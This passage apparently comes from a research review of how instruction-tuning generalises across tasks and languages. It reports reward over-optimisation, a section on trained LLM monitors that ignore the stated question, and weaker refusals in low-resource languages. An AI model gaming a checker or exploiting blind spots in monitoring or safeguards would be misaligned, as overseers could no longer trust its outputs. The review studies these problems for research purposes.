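The training clearly carried over to new constraints, but the model became worse at following the rest of the request. One prompt contained a word problem about the price of flowers and an instruction to use certain keywords in the answer. The trained model kept repeating the keywords and never solved the problem. This is another case of over-optimisation, caused here by a checker that was accurate but tested only the constraint.

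Adding a reward model for general quality recovered most of the lost AlpacaEval 2 score, but the gain on new constraints fell from about 19 points to less than 5. Pyatkin and colleagues tried only one way of combining the two rewards, so a better balance may exist. For now, the 19-point gain overstates how much useful instruction following the training produced.

They also compared reinforcement learning with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. With the same starting model and prompts, reinforcement learning scored 10 points higher than DPO on IFEval, which tests familiar constraints, but only 1.3 points higher on IFBench, which tests new ones. This weakens the case that the choice of algorithm is the main reason for success on new constraints.

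### From single prompts to conversations

A simple program can't check many of the conditions in real instructions. It takes judgement to tell whether a business letter is tactful, or whether a schedule respects a preference that the user only implied. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) had experts write prompts with many such conditions, each prompt with a rubric of 10 to 40 criteria. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on about 900 of these prompts. Another language model, GPT-5-mini, checked each response against the rubric, and the reward was the share of criteria the response met.

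On similar prompts kept out of training, the share of criteria that the model met rose from 57.9% to 73.4%. An untrained model about 60 times its size met 73.9%. Mehta and colleagues then used two outside benchmarks, which score a response only if it passes the whole task:

| Benchmark | What it measures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvancedIF | Instructions in a single message | 34.1% | 40.1% |
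| AdvancedIF | Standing instructions from a developer | 22.5% | 34.9% |
| AdvancedIF | Conditions from earlier in a conversation | 28.8% | 35.9% |
| MultiChallenge | Keeping to an instruction over several turns | 23.6% | 45.7% |
| MultiChallenge | Staying consistent with earlier replies | 33.5% | 44.0% |
| MultiChallenge | Using facts from earlier in the conversation | 59.5% | 65.3% |

Every training prompt was a single message, yet the largest gain was in keeping to an instruction over several turns. Mehta and colleagues suggest that both kinds of task require keeping track of many requirements without dropping any. That is plausible, but they did not test it. The results come from one training run, and all four authors work at Surge AI, which sells training data, so an independent replication would be valuable.

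The figure of 900 examples also understates the human work. The public prompts from the same project have about 21 criteria each. If the training prompts are similar, experts wrote nearly 19,000 criteria, checked them against an AI grader and reviewed one another's work. The result does suggest that nobody had to write rubrics for conversations.

Ren, He and colleagues (2025), in *Instructions are all you need*, used no human judgements of responses in training. They had GPT-4o add up to five constraints to each of 3,000 instructions. A program checked the simple constraints, and a trained reward model judged the others, such as a particular style. To make the labels for the reward model, they had the policy answer an instruction with and without a given constraint, then labelled the first response as meeting the constraint and the second as not. Some of these labels must be wrong, since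 a response can be formal without anyone asking, but the labels agreed closely with human judgements on a sample.

Ren and colleagues trained eight models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. All eight improved on conversations of several turns, by between 0.4 and 9.6 points. On instructions for agents (models that act with tools), seven improved by between 1.7 and 6.1 points, and one fell by 0.3. Writing scores hardly changed. Seven models gained between 0.1 and 0.4 and one lost 0.5, on a test where the models scored between 3.9 and 7.6 before training. The method seems to teach models to meet conditions, which helps less when the task is to write well.

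### When training overrides the instruction

A model can also do well on a new task without reading the instruction closely. *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (Martin and Roger, 2026) studies models that act as classifiers. The prompt contains a question and a transcript, and the model answers yes or no. Changing the question while keeping the transcript shows whether the model is following the instruction.

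Training models to spot users who wanted help with cyberattacks also made them better at judging whether an AI agent had taken dangerous actions that nobody had requested. It gave 75% of the improvement that training on the agent transcripts would have given. Rewording the question or asking for "yes" and "no" instead of "1" and "0" made no difference.

But Martin and Roger also found two ways in which the models ignored part of the prompt, one of which they call overflowing. A model trained on the question "Is this a cyber attack?" also answered yes to chemical harms and misinformation. Its training examples fitted the broader rule "Is this harmful?" just as well, and the model used that rule even though the prompt spelled out the narrower one.

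The other failure is sticking, in which the model responds to a new question as if it were still being asked the old one. Martin and Roger gave the trained model the kind of conversation it was trained on and asked whether the user was French. The model still said yes to the harmful conversations, although it had answered this question correctly before training.

These failures are easy to miss. A developer who tested the model only on new kinds of harm might mistake overflowing for excellent generalisation. The agent transcripts looked different enough from the training data that sticking did not show up on them. The trained model's IFEval score was unchanged, so an ordinary test of instruction following would not have revealed the problem.

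Martin and Roger then trained the model on general instructions, which reduced both failures considerably and lowered performance on the original question only slightly. The order of training matters because a classification example has a one-word answer, while an ordinary response in their data averaged about 4,000 tokens, so the long responses outweigh the short ones if the two are mixed. Training on classification first avoided this. In one experiment, the benefit of 3,000 classification examples remained after training on 200,000 general ones.

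The general training needed no new human demonstrations, because Martin and Roger took prompts from a public collection and had the original model write the responses. This suggests that the model's earlier ability to follow instructions was still available and that training could restore it with fairly little effort. Most of their experiments used one model family, Qwen3, and only a few classification tasks.

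### What decides whether it carries over

The variety of the training tasks matters more than the number of examples. The FLAN and T0 comparison also suggested this. Pyatkin and colleagues found that training with up to five or six constraints per prompt worked better than training with up to three, even though no IFBench prompt has more than two. Training on a wider range of numbers than the test required worked as well as training on the exact range, and often better. The kind of variety also matters. Once a model had trained on the 29 new types of constraint, adding IFEval's types made little difference to its IFBench score.

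Some omissions also lower performance more than others. When Pyatkin and colleagues left all length constraints or all keyword constraints out of training, IFEval scores dropped the most. Leaving out constraints on capital letters or formatting barely changed them. So far, a developer deciding what to label can only find out by experiment which tasks can be left out because training on the others is enough.

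Training usually helps less on tasks that differ more from the training tasks. Mehta and colleagues used rubrics to train a much larger model, GLM 4.6, in a simulated customer-support business. It gained 11.4 points on new tasks in the same simulation, but only 4.5 to 7.4 points on three outside tests of tool use. It already scored 91% on one of those tests, which left little room for improvement. Among the classifiers, training on cyberattacks helped more with dangerous agent actions than training on chemical harms or film reviews did.

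However, less familiar tasks are not always harder. A new topic in an unfamiliar language can be easier for a model than a familiar topic with an unusual instruction, because the model's usual kind of response is still right for the new topic but wrong for the unusual instruction. Sticking appeared when the transcript was familiar and only the question had changed, and the false premise about socks came in an ordinary-looking question. Clymer and colleagues found much the same in reward models, which handled a new subject better than a request for a wrong answer.

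The base model must also already have the ability. Fu and Liu found that reinforcement learning mainly made the first answer more accurate. When they allowed many attempts, the supervised models found the correct answer about as often as the models trained with reinforcement learning, so there was little sign that this training made new answers possible.

The results from Ren and colleagues fit this too. Three of their eight models came from one series, with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. On IFEval, where the constraints resembled those in training, the smallest gained most:

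| Parameters | Gain on IFEval | Gain on conversations of several turns |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 16.5 | 1.1 |
| 7 billion | 10.0 | 2.4 |
| 14 billion | 8.8 | 9.6 |

The smallest model had the most to learn about familiar constraints but was least able to use what it learned on other tasks. The pattern is less regular in the other series, where the models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters gained 1.3, 0.4 and 4.0 points on conversations. The largest model in both series gained the most on conversations. Ouyang and colleagues had left open how this kind of generalisation changes as models become more capable, and six models are too few to settle the question.

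## Following instructions in languages with few labels

Language is the best-measured case of instruction following with few labels, because researchers can give a model the same request in two languages and compare the replies. InstructGPT's French story was a single case, but later studies trained models on examples in some languages and tested them systematically in others.

A bad reply to a question in Japanese can have three causes. The model may misunderstand the question, it may understand but reply in English, or it may reply in Japanese but less well than it would have in English. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Language Imbalance Driven Rewarding for Multilingual Self-Improving*, give a sense of how much this matters. They put the same 100 instructions to Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, in seven languages, and GPT-4 scored the replies from 0 to 10. They also had the model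 translate its own English replies into the other languages:

| Language | Reply to the instruction in that language | The model's translation of its English reply |
|---|---|---|
| English | 9.60 | – |
| Spanish | 8.34 | 9.32 |
| Italian | 6.66 | 8.72 |
| French | 6.43 | 9.17 |
| German | 4.69 | 8.96 |
| Russian | 2.21 | 7.75 |
| Japanese | 0.76 | 7.89 |

Llama 3 could evidently write a decent answer in Japanese. When asked in Japanese, it scored only 0.76, at least partly because it tended to reply in the wrong language, which Yang and colleagues note for both Japanese and Russian. The drop from 9.60 to 7.89 is a better measure of how much worse its Japanese was than its English.

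### Forty examples in other languages

In *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality*, Shaham, Herzig and colleagues (2024) studied supervised fine-tuning with PaLM 2-S, a Google model pretrained on hundreds of languages. They took 4,640 English instructions with responses and used Google Translate to translate them into 11 other languages, including Spanish and Swahili. They then fine-tuned a separate model on each language and tested all 12 models in all 12 languages.

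A larger PaLM 2 model compared each model's responses with those of the model trained entirely in the test language, so a score of 50% means that a model did as well as one trained on 4,640 examples in that language. Every model followed instructions to some extent in languages it was not fine-tuned on. The model trained only on Hindi had the lowest average, but it still scored above 30% in 9 of the other 11 languages. The model trained on English had the highest average.

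Shaham and colleagues then replaced 40 of the English examples (1%) with examples in the other 11 languages, about four per language. This clearly improved the responses in those languages. In a second experiment, they added examples only in Arabic, Finnish, Italian, Russian and Swahili. Scores also rose in six languages that had no examples, including Hebrew, Hindi and Chinese.

With the total number of examples fixed, going from one training language to four raised the average score in the six untrained languages to almost 50%, and further languages added little. Similarly, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Monolingual or Multilingual Instruction Tuning*, had found that for languages in the training data, one model tuned on several languages did at least as well as a separate model for each, using the same amount of computation.

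Shaham and colleagues inspected the responses and found that their models consistently replied in the language of the instruction, even when trained on only one other language. The 40 examples therefore can't have worked by teaching the model which language to use. They must have improved the replies in some other way, which the researchers did not identify.

The scores compare models within the same language, so they do not show whether the replies were as good as English ones. Human raters found the models trained in Spanish, Russian and Hebrew about as good as published results for English, but they rated only 50 responses per language. All the results come from one base model and machine-translated data.

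Shaham and colleagues could not predict which languages would help each other. Speakers of Serbian and Croatian understand one another, but training in either language helped the other no more than it helped the five remaining Slavic languages in the study. The amount of pretraining text in a language correlated only weakly (0.22) with how much other languages gained from training in it. The researchers who studied reused reward models had the same difficulty.

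### Preference training in one language or five

Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, asked the same question about preference training. They used Cohere's Aya 23 8B, which had already gone through supervised fine-tuning in all 23 of its languages, so the languages they call "unseen" were absent only from the preference training.

They compared 50,000 English prompts with 50,000 prompts split equally between English, Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese. They trained some models with DPO and others with RLOO, a reinforcement-learning method that relies on a reward model, as PPO does. GPT-4 Turbo then compared the trained models with the original in the languages absent from preference training:

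| Preference training in | Method | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | DPO | 42.9% | 40.9% |
| English only | RLOO | 46.3% | 39.3% |
| Five languages | DPO | 43.3% | 39.5% |
| Five languages | RLOO | 54.9% | 35.5% |

The rest were ties. English-only training helped a little in other languages. Adding four languages helped a lot with RLOO but hardly at all with DPO. The comparison is slightly uneven, since the first two rows are averages over 22 languages and the last two are averages over 18.

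A Cohere reward model, rather than people, judged all of these responses. RLOO needed only the prompts, which were machine-translated from English. This arrangement, which InstructGPT's design made possible, requires little human labelling. The reward model seems to have been adequate, since it agreed with GPT-4's rankings 87.3% of the time on average across the 23 languages, compared with 87.9% in English.

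More prompts did not always improve quality. When Dang and colleagues used RLOO with 230,000 prompts in all 23 languages, quality fell sharply after half a pass through the data. They suspect over-optimisation, because more languages and prompts give the policy more chances to find replies that the reward model scores too highly.

Yang and colleagues also trained without a reward model. They assumed that Llama 3's English reply, translated by the model itself, would usually be better than its direct reply in another language, and trained the model on the resulting pairs with a variant of DPO. After one round, its wins over the original model exceeded its losses by 15.3 percentage points in English, 61.5 in Russian, and 32.2 in Chinese, which this training did not include. Given how poorly the original model scored in Russian, much of the gain there may have come simply from replying in Russian.

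### Replies in the wrong language

Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, measured wrong-language replies directly. Language confusion is their term for a reply that is wholly or partly in a language the user did not want. They tested 15 languages in two settings. In one, the user writes in Korean, say, and implicitly expects a reply in Korean. In the other, the user writes in English and explicitly asks for Korean. A response passed only if every line was in the right language:

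| Model | User writes in the language | User asks for it in English |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 48.3% | 38.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 46.0% | 30.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.0% | 81.4% |
| Mistral Large | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| Command R+ | 99.2% | 91.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.9% | 92.4% |

Llama 2 and Llama 3 never passed a test of replying in Korean when the user wrote in Korean. The failures came from instruction tuning rather than pretraining. Llama 3 70B passed 94.7% of the time across Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Vietnamese and Chinese before instruction tuning, and 12.1% afterwards. Llama 3.1 shows that a developer can nearly eliminate the problem for ordinary questions. Long, complicated requests remained harder, and GPT-4o passed only 82.1% of the time on such requests in English for a reply in another language.

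Marchisio and colleagues suspected English-centred tuning, and tested this by fine-tuning Cohere's Command R Base themselves. In their multilingual version, 90% of the demonstrations were still in English:

| Training | User writes in the language | User asks for it in English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 1.1% |
| English demonstrations | 77.8% | 78.3% |
| The same, then English preferences | 74.3% | 85.7% |
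| Demonstrations, 10% in other languages | 98.3% | 78.2% |
| The same, then preferences, 50% in other languages | 98.9% | 89.4% |

Training on English examples alone taught the model to obey "Reply in French", which is an ordinary English instruction. But it made the model worse at answering French questions in French, because the English examples were equally consistent with replying in the user's language and with always replying in English. Having 10% of the examples in other languages was enough to teach the model to reply in the user's language.

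The fix was less complete for single words. A separate test checked replies that had passed the first test for stray words or characters from another language. The untrained base model avoided them in 98.7% of those replies, compared with 93.4% after multilingual demonstrations and preference training.

PaLM 2 avoided the problem when tuned only on English, which Shaham and colleagues attribute to its more multilingual pretraining. *Zero-shot cross-lingual transfer in instruction tuning of large language models* (Chirkova, 2024) found that even English-centred models can learn from English data to reply helpfully in the right language, given enough data and training settings chosen with other languages in mind. The replies still had low factual accuracy and occasional fluency errors, so a reply in the right language is not necessarily as good as an English one.

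Some remedies need no further training. Giving Command R Base five worked examples in the prompt raised its pass rate to 99.0%, even though none of the examples were in the language being tested. Sampling less randomly also helps, because models tend to switch language at points where many next words are about equally likely. *TLPO* (2026) corrects individual word choices during training, and *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) edits the neurons involved.

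Reinforcement learning can bring the problem back in the model's written reasoning. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites an experiment in which rewarding only correct answers reduced a small model's language consistency to zero. Adding a reward for consistency fixed this without reducing accuracy.

### The remaining gap in helpfulness

A test can isolate how well a model understands a request by keeping the task the same and changing only the language of the instruction. *IFMTBench* (2026) does this using translation tasks with extra conditions, with instructions in seven languages. For Qwen3.5 0.8B, a very small model, the score for meeting the conditions varied by 26.9% across instruction languages, and by 53.8% when there were several conditions at once. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 3.3% and 1.2%, so misunderstanding is now mostly a problem for small models,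 at least in these seven languages.

A broader test, *Marco-Bench-MIF* (Zeng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), translates the whole IFEval benchmark into 30 languages. Models from 2024 or earlier reached 75–85% accuracy in high-resource languages such as German and Chinese, which have plenty of text for pretraining, and 50–60% in low-resource ones such as Yoruba and Nepali.

Newer results come from Jayakumar, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *IndicIFEval*, who tested 14 languages of South Asia. They used the same 321 prompts in every language, and a response passed only if it met all the conditions:

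| Model | English | Average of 14 languages | Lowest of the 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.3% | 90.0% | 86.0% (Odia) |
| GPT-5 | 95.0% | 88.9% | 80.4% (Sanskrit) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.2% | 76.1% | 64.8% (Sanskrit) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91.6% | 72.0% | 63.5% (Odia) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.6% | 38.2% | 28.0% (Odia) |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 65.4% | 25.8% | 21.5% (Tamil) |

The gap is five or six points for the two strongest models in the table, both from 2025, and more than 40 for Llama 3.1 8B. Even a five-point gap can roughly double the failure rate. Gemini 3 Pro failed 4.7% of the English prompts and 10.0% of the others.

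Some of the gap may come from the tests themselves. Zeng and colleagues found that machine-translated prompts understate accuracy by 7–22% compared with prompts adapted to the language. A rule about capital letters, for example, makes no sense in Chinese. Native speakers checked the prompts in IndicIFEval, which should reduce this problem. But Jayakumar and colleagues note that some conditions, such as starting a reply with a given word, are still unnatural or ungrammatical in many of the benchmark's languages.

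Models had little trouble with formatting and were much better at avoiding a forbidden word than at including a required one. They did badly when a prompt in another language required a reply in English. For Hindi, the average gap on these prompts was 28 points, compared with 11 to 16 for other kinds of condition. These models write best in English, so the difficulty is in following the request rather than in writing the reply.

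### Reinforcement learning in one language

For tasks with checkable answers, a developer can train in another language without any preference labels. Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO Beyond English*, did this on logic and mathematics puzzles with nine small models, none above 8 billion parameters. (GRPO is a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm.) They trained each model separately in 11 languages and tested it in all of them. The table shows how many percentage points the models gained on average on new puzzles of the trained kinds:

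| Tested in | Trained in English | Trained in the test language |
|---|---|---|
| German | 22.9 | 26.4 |
| Spanish | 22.7 | 27.5 |
| Telugu | 18.9 | 31.2 |
| Swahili | 17.3 | 32.2 |

English training achieved more than 80% of the possible gain in German and Spanish, but only 61% in Telugu and 54% in Swahili. Transfer was weakest in the languages with the fewest labels. The gap between English and Swahili training was smaller on kinds of puzzle absent from training, where English training raised Swahili scores by 5.9 points and Swahili training raised them by 7.4.

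On average, each model did 1.3 to 4.1 points better with a reward for reasoning in English than with one for reasoning in the prompt's language. The advantage was largest in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili. Reasoning in English lets a model use its strongest language for most of the work, but a user who reads only Swahili can't follow the reasoning.

Despite some gains, training in Swahili or Telugu made the already fine-tuned Qwen3 models much worse at puzzles with English content. Many models also got worse at difficult mathematics when their training contained no English. Qwen3 4B's scores fell by an average of 15.7 points in its training language and 20.7 points in other languages. Each result comes from a single training run, and Dobler and colleagues did not tune the settings for each model. Tuning them might have reduced the losses.

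What a model learns from demonstrations seems to carry over to other languages less well than what it learns from reinforcement learning. In *Beyond English-Centric Training* (2025), a model trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics in German scored 20 points higher on common-sense questions in Chinese than one trained by supervised fine-tuning. This result doesn't settle how well open-ended help carries over, since a program checked the answers.

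### Refusing harmful requests

The benchmarks above measure helpfulness, but a model that can keep to a word limit in Nepali may still comply with a harmful request it would refuse in English. Dang and colleagues cite earlier findings that models' safeguards were weaker in low-resource languages, and think reward models probably share this weakness because developers usually build them from language models. If so, adding unlabelled prompts in those languages would not reliably teach a model to refuse harmful requests, and the reward model could even reward bad answers.

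The helpfulness scores don't measure the current gap in refusals. GPT-5's refusal gap could be larger or smaller than its six-point gap in South Asian languages. To find out, a developer has to test harmful requests in each language and have someone who reads that language check the judgements.

### What a few labels per language buy

A few examples help most when the model can already use the language and only has to unlearn a specific behavior, such as replying in English. In that case, the examples take very little human work. Shaham and colleagues used about four per language, all machine-translated, so nobody had to write or judge anything new in Finnish or Hebrew. Translation isn't always good enough, though, as the experiments on reused reward models showed.

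A small share of non-English fine-tuning data is not enough for every model. InstructGPT's share was probably similar to PaLM 2's or larger, yet InstructGPT often replied in English to prompts in other languages. A small share was probably enough for PaLM 2 because it was pretrained on far more of the world's languages.

A few examples help much less in a language the model knows poorly. Dobler and colleagues also trained models on all 11 languages at once, which gave each language roughly 2,900 of the 32,000 prompts. In Swahili, this raised the gain from 17.3 points with English-only training to 20.7, still far below the 32.2 points from training entirely in Swahili. In Spanish, the mixed training came within 3.3 points of training entirely in Spanish.

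## What rule the model learns from the labels

Jan Leike, who worked on InstructGPT with Ouyang and colleagues, later wrote on Twitter that OpenAI still did not know why its models followed instructions in other languages after training almost entirely on English. He wished someone would figure it out.

In an online discussion of his remark, one participant saw nothing puzzling. They argued that if a model can already write German, "follow instructions" is the only natural rule for it to learn from English examples, just as an AI that has learned to drive red cars can also drive blue ones. Others replied that expecting a result is not the same as explaining it. Hunter-gatherers, for example, would not have been surprised to see lightning start a fire, but they had no idea how it did so. Another participant pointed out that there must be some ways of encoding an instruction that a model could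 not follow, so we still need to explain why German isn't one of them.

The model had already learned German in pretraining, which is part of the answer but doesn't explain why training in English made it use German to do what users ask. English examples also fit the rule "always reply in English", and both InstructGPT and Command R Base seem to have learned something close to it. This evidence does not fit the claim that only one rule is natural.

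Researchers have offered three main explanations for why a few labels change a model's behaviour so widely. Training may bring out an ability the model already had, change internal features that many languages and tasks share, or select a character whose traits show up across tasks. These explanations are compatible, but they suggest different experiments.

### An ability the model already had

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format to use when interacting with users. If so, a few examples should be enough for the later training.

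"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, a model from Meta, on 1,000 examples, without preference labels or reinforcement learning. The researchers wrote 200 of the examples, took 750 from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and took 50 from an existing collection of tasks. On 300 new prompts, people judged the resulting model, LIMA, to have given a response at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and as DaVinci003's, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%. LIMA also did better than the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

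Zhou and colleagues tested LIMA on 20 prompts unlike anything in its training data, and it met the requirements of 80% of them, compared with 88% of 50 randomly chosen prompts. That is encouraging, but with only 20 prompts the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 92%. LIMA could also hold a conversation without having seen one in fine-tuning, though adding 30 example conversations greatly improved its performance. It refused less reliably, responding safely to only 6 of 10 test prompts with malicious intent, even though its training data had 13 examples of refusing all or part of a request.

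A thousand examples could still have taught LIMA how to match a response to a request. To test this, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the responses from LIMA's dataset with every instruction left blank. An AI judge preferred this model to one trained normally on the same data 43.3% of the time, compared with only 2.4% for the base model without fine-tuning.

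The base model seems able to match responses to instructions before fine-tuning. Hewitt and colleagues gave it an instruction and measured the probability of two responses, one written for that instruction and one for another. The right response was the more probable 80.4% of the time before fine-tuning and 77.4% afterwards. According to them, a base model usually fails to give the right response because it assigns an even higher probability to other kinds of text, such as a list of further questions.

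They then trained models on a single kind of task and tested them on general instructions. The table shows how often the judge preferred these models to normally trained ones:

| Fine-tuned on | Llama 2 7B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Python code | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Mathematics word problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

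A model trained only on poems gave a sensible prose answer when asked how US states got their names. The models trained on chess were the exception and answered almost everything with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this is partly because nearly all the games began with one of a few moves. The OLMo results matter because OLMo's developers did not intentionally include instruction data in pretraining, whereas nobody outside Meta can rule that out for Llama 2.

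The last experiment used no training at all. Hewitt and colleagues wrote three rules by hand and combined them with Llama 2's own predictions:

$$p_a(w\mid x)=\frac{p_{\text{base}}(w\mid x)\;p_{\text{rules}}(w\mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

Here w is a possible next word, x is the text so far, and Z(x) scales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. One rule makes the response more likely to end as it gets longer, and another penalises words already used. The remaining rule raises or lowers the scores of 15 words by fixed amounts. For example, it lowers the scores of "I" and "should", which base models tended to use in mistaken refusals. Each extra point in a word's score multiplies its odds relative to any other word by about 2.7.

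With these rules, Llama 2 won 24.4% of comparisons, about as many as it won after the best single-task training. Leaving out any one rule lowered the win rate to between 10.4% and 16.3%. None of the rules involves instructions, and ending sooner and repeating less would work as well in French as in English. If fine-tuning makes changes this simple, it is less surprising that they carry over to other languages. However, the rules produced many poor answers, and the researchers had tuned them on sample instructions.

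The superficial alignment hypothesis is also hard to define precisely. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that supporters cite different kinds of evidence for it. Some point to how few examples a model needs, others to how few parameters have to change, and others to a good prompt being enough. Terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities" have no agreed definition, and critics have used this against the hypothesis. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) argues that success with few examples shows only that superficial methods work to some degree.

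The evidence on whether fine-tuning can teach new abilities is mixed. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) cites one study in which models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in pretraining data, and another in which small models seemed to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch. Either way, bringing out an existing ability can't be the full explanation, because a pretrained model can produce helpful answers, insults and confident mistakes, and the hypothesis doesn't predict which of these a given set of labels will bring out on a new task.

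### Features shared by languages and tasks

Someone in the online discussion suggested that a model handles ideas in much the same way in every language, and converts them to and from particular languages separately. Training in English would then change the shared part. This explanation was a guess at the time.

In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) trained several models with DPO on 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic English text, then gave them the openings of toxic passages in 17 languages. They sampled 25 continuations of each opening and measured the share of openings that produced at least one toxic continuation. This share fell from 46.8% to 3.9% for mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters, and from 64.2% to 20.1% for Llama 3 8B. Llama's drop may be proportionally smaller because they adjusted less than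 2% of the larger models' parameters in training.

To find out why, Li and colleagues looked at individual neurons in mGPT. Each neuron responds to a certain pattern in the text so far and, when active, makes certain words more likely. Using English comments, they found the 100 neurons whose output was most closely linked to toxicity. They kept the 36 that were active when the model continued toxic English prompts. Some of these neurons promoted words for the same idea in several languages at once.

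Turning down those 36 neurons, out of 196,608 in the model, reduced average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032 without any training. Turning up just four of them made harmless openings such as "I want to" continue in sexually explicit ways in Chinese, French and Spanish. DPO had also made the 36 neurons less active in all the languages. Together, these results are good evidence that English training worked on something the languages share, at least in this model.

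The explanation also implies that training should carry over best to languages that the model represents most like English. Li and colleagues measured this similarity by how well mGPT's internal representation of a sentence could be used to identify its English translation. The measure had a correlation of 0.73 with the drop in toxicity, which accounts for about half of the variation between languages. Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech improved least. Earlier attempts to predict transfer from grammar or the amount of pretraining text had largely failed, so similarity inside the model may be a better guide for developers deciding which languages need labels.

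Avoiding toxic text is very different from following instructions. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which training models to refuse malicious requests transferred poorly to other languages, including well-resourced ones such as Chinese. If shared features explain both results, refusal must depend on features that the languages share less.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, looked for features shared by different tasks. They trained copies of the same base models on the same mathematics data, some by supervised fine-tuning and some by reinforcement learning, and tested them on other subjects. The scores for Qwen3 4B were:

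| Test | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 26.0 | 68.4 | 77.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20.1 | 19.6 | 50.5 |
| SciQ (science) | 78.5 | 51.8 | 89.5 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 36.0 | 34.4 | 39.3 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 23.6 | 25.8 | 27.2 |

The jump on CommonsenseQA may come more from answering in the right form than from better reasoning, since guessing would score 20% on its five-option questions. Another model, Qwen2.5 7B, scored 77.6 on that test before either kind of training, 76.1 after reinforcement learning and 30.1 after supervised fine-tuning, so the main benefit of reinforcement learning there was avoiding the large drop.

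Shi and colleagues broke the models' internal activity down into features and compared them. Supervised fine-tuning quickly created many features that the base model lacked, while reinforcement learning mostly changed how strongly existing ones were active. On questions that the reinforcement-learning model got right and the base model got wrong, they found 50 features in Qwen3 4B and 16 in Qwen2.5 7B that were more active in the trained model on all five non-mathematical tests.

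Switching these features off in the trained models turned 14% to 46% of their correct answers into wrong ones. Turning them up in the base models corrected 12.5% to 56% of their wrong answers. The effects were in the same direction on two other tests that were not used to choose the features.

The second result is weaker than it looks, because the base models had answered all of these questions wrong and changing their answers could only raise their scores. On a question with four options, a model that replaces a wrong answer with another at random will be right a third of the time, and only one of the ten reported gains was far above that. The losses in the trained models are better evidence, although interfering with a network can make it fail for many reasons. The training also rewarded correct mathematics rather than responses people preferred, so the findings may not apply to RLHF.

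### A character that governs behaviour

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic start from the fact that predicting text means predicting the people in it. To continue a forum argument or a novel, a model has to represent what each person wants, believes and would say next. In their persona selection model, pretraining teaches a language model to simulate many such characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits then largely determine how the model responds to users.

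On this view, training on a response makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give it, so we can predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character that is. This suggests an answer to Leike's question. Someone who helpfully answers a question in English would probably be just as helpful in French, so thousands of helpful English responses are evidence of a character who is helpful in any language.

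Some of the evidence comes from training that contains no examples of the behaviour. In one experiment that Marks and colleagues describe, researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they later told the model to respond as Pangolin, it wrote in German, although the training had included no such responses. In another experiment, adding more descriptions of well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining data made the finished assistant behave better, and adding descriptions of malicious ones made it behave worse.

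Researchers have also found internal features for traits such as sycophancy and secrecy. These features are active when a model processes text about people with those traits, and artificially activating them produces the same traits in the Assistant. Another study found a direction in models' internal activity that separates the Assistant from other characters. Before fine-tuning, the direction already represented helpful, professional people. Marks and colleagues warn that features carried over from pretraining may be easier for current methods to find, which would make this evidence look stronger than it is.

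It is quite hard to say what evidence would count against the persona selection model. Some chatbots have claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, or contradicted themselves about whether 3 + 5 = 8, mistakes that people seldom make. Marks and colleagues attribute them to the language model's limited ability to portray the Assistant. This is plausible, but the same explanation could account for almost any odd behaviour.

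They also leave open how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant accounts for. In one of their tests, a user's message proposed a coin flip to choose between a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to prefer and one it tends to avoid. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue it. The model gave an 88% probability to the outcome that led to the preferred task and 1% to the other. The base model showed no such bias. The Assistant's preferences had therefore affected text that the Assistant was not supposed to be writing. *are we aligning the model or just its mask*, a commentary on the theory, observes that the effect of common alignment techniques depends on how much of the model's behaviour the Assistant character explains.

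### Labels that fit more than one rule

All three explanations leave open which rule the model learns, because more than one rule fits the same labels. A model could learn to do what was asked, or to produce responses a labeller would approve of. As long as labellers can tell whether a response does what was asked, both rules lead to the same responses, so training cannot favour one over the other.

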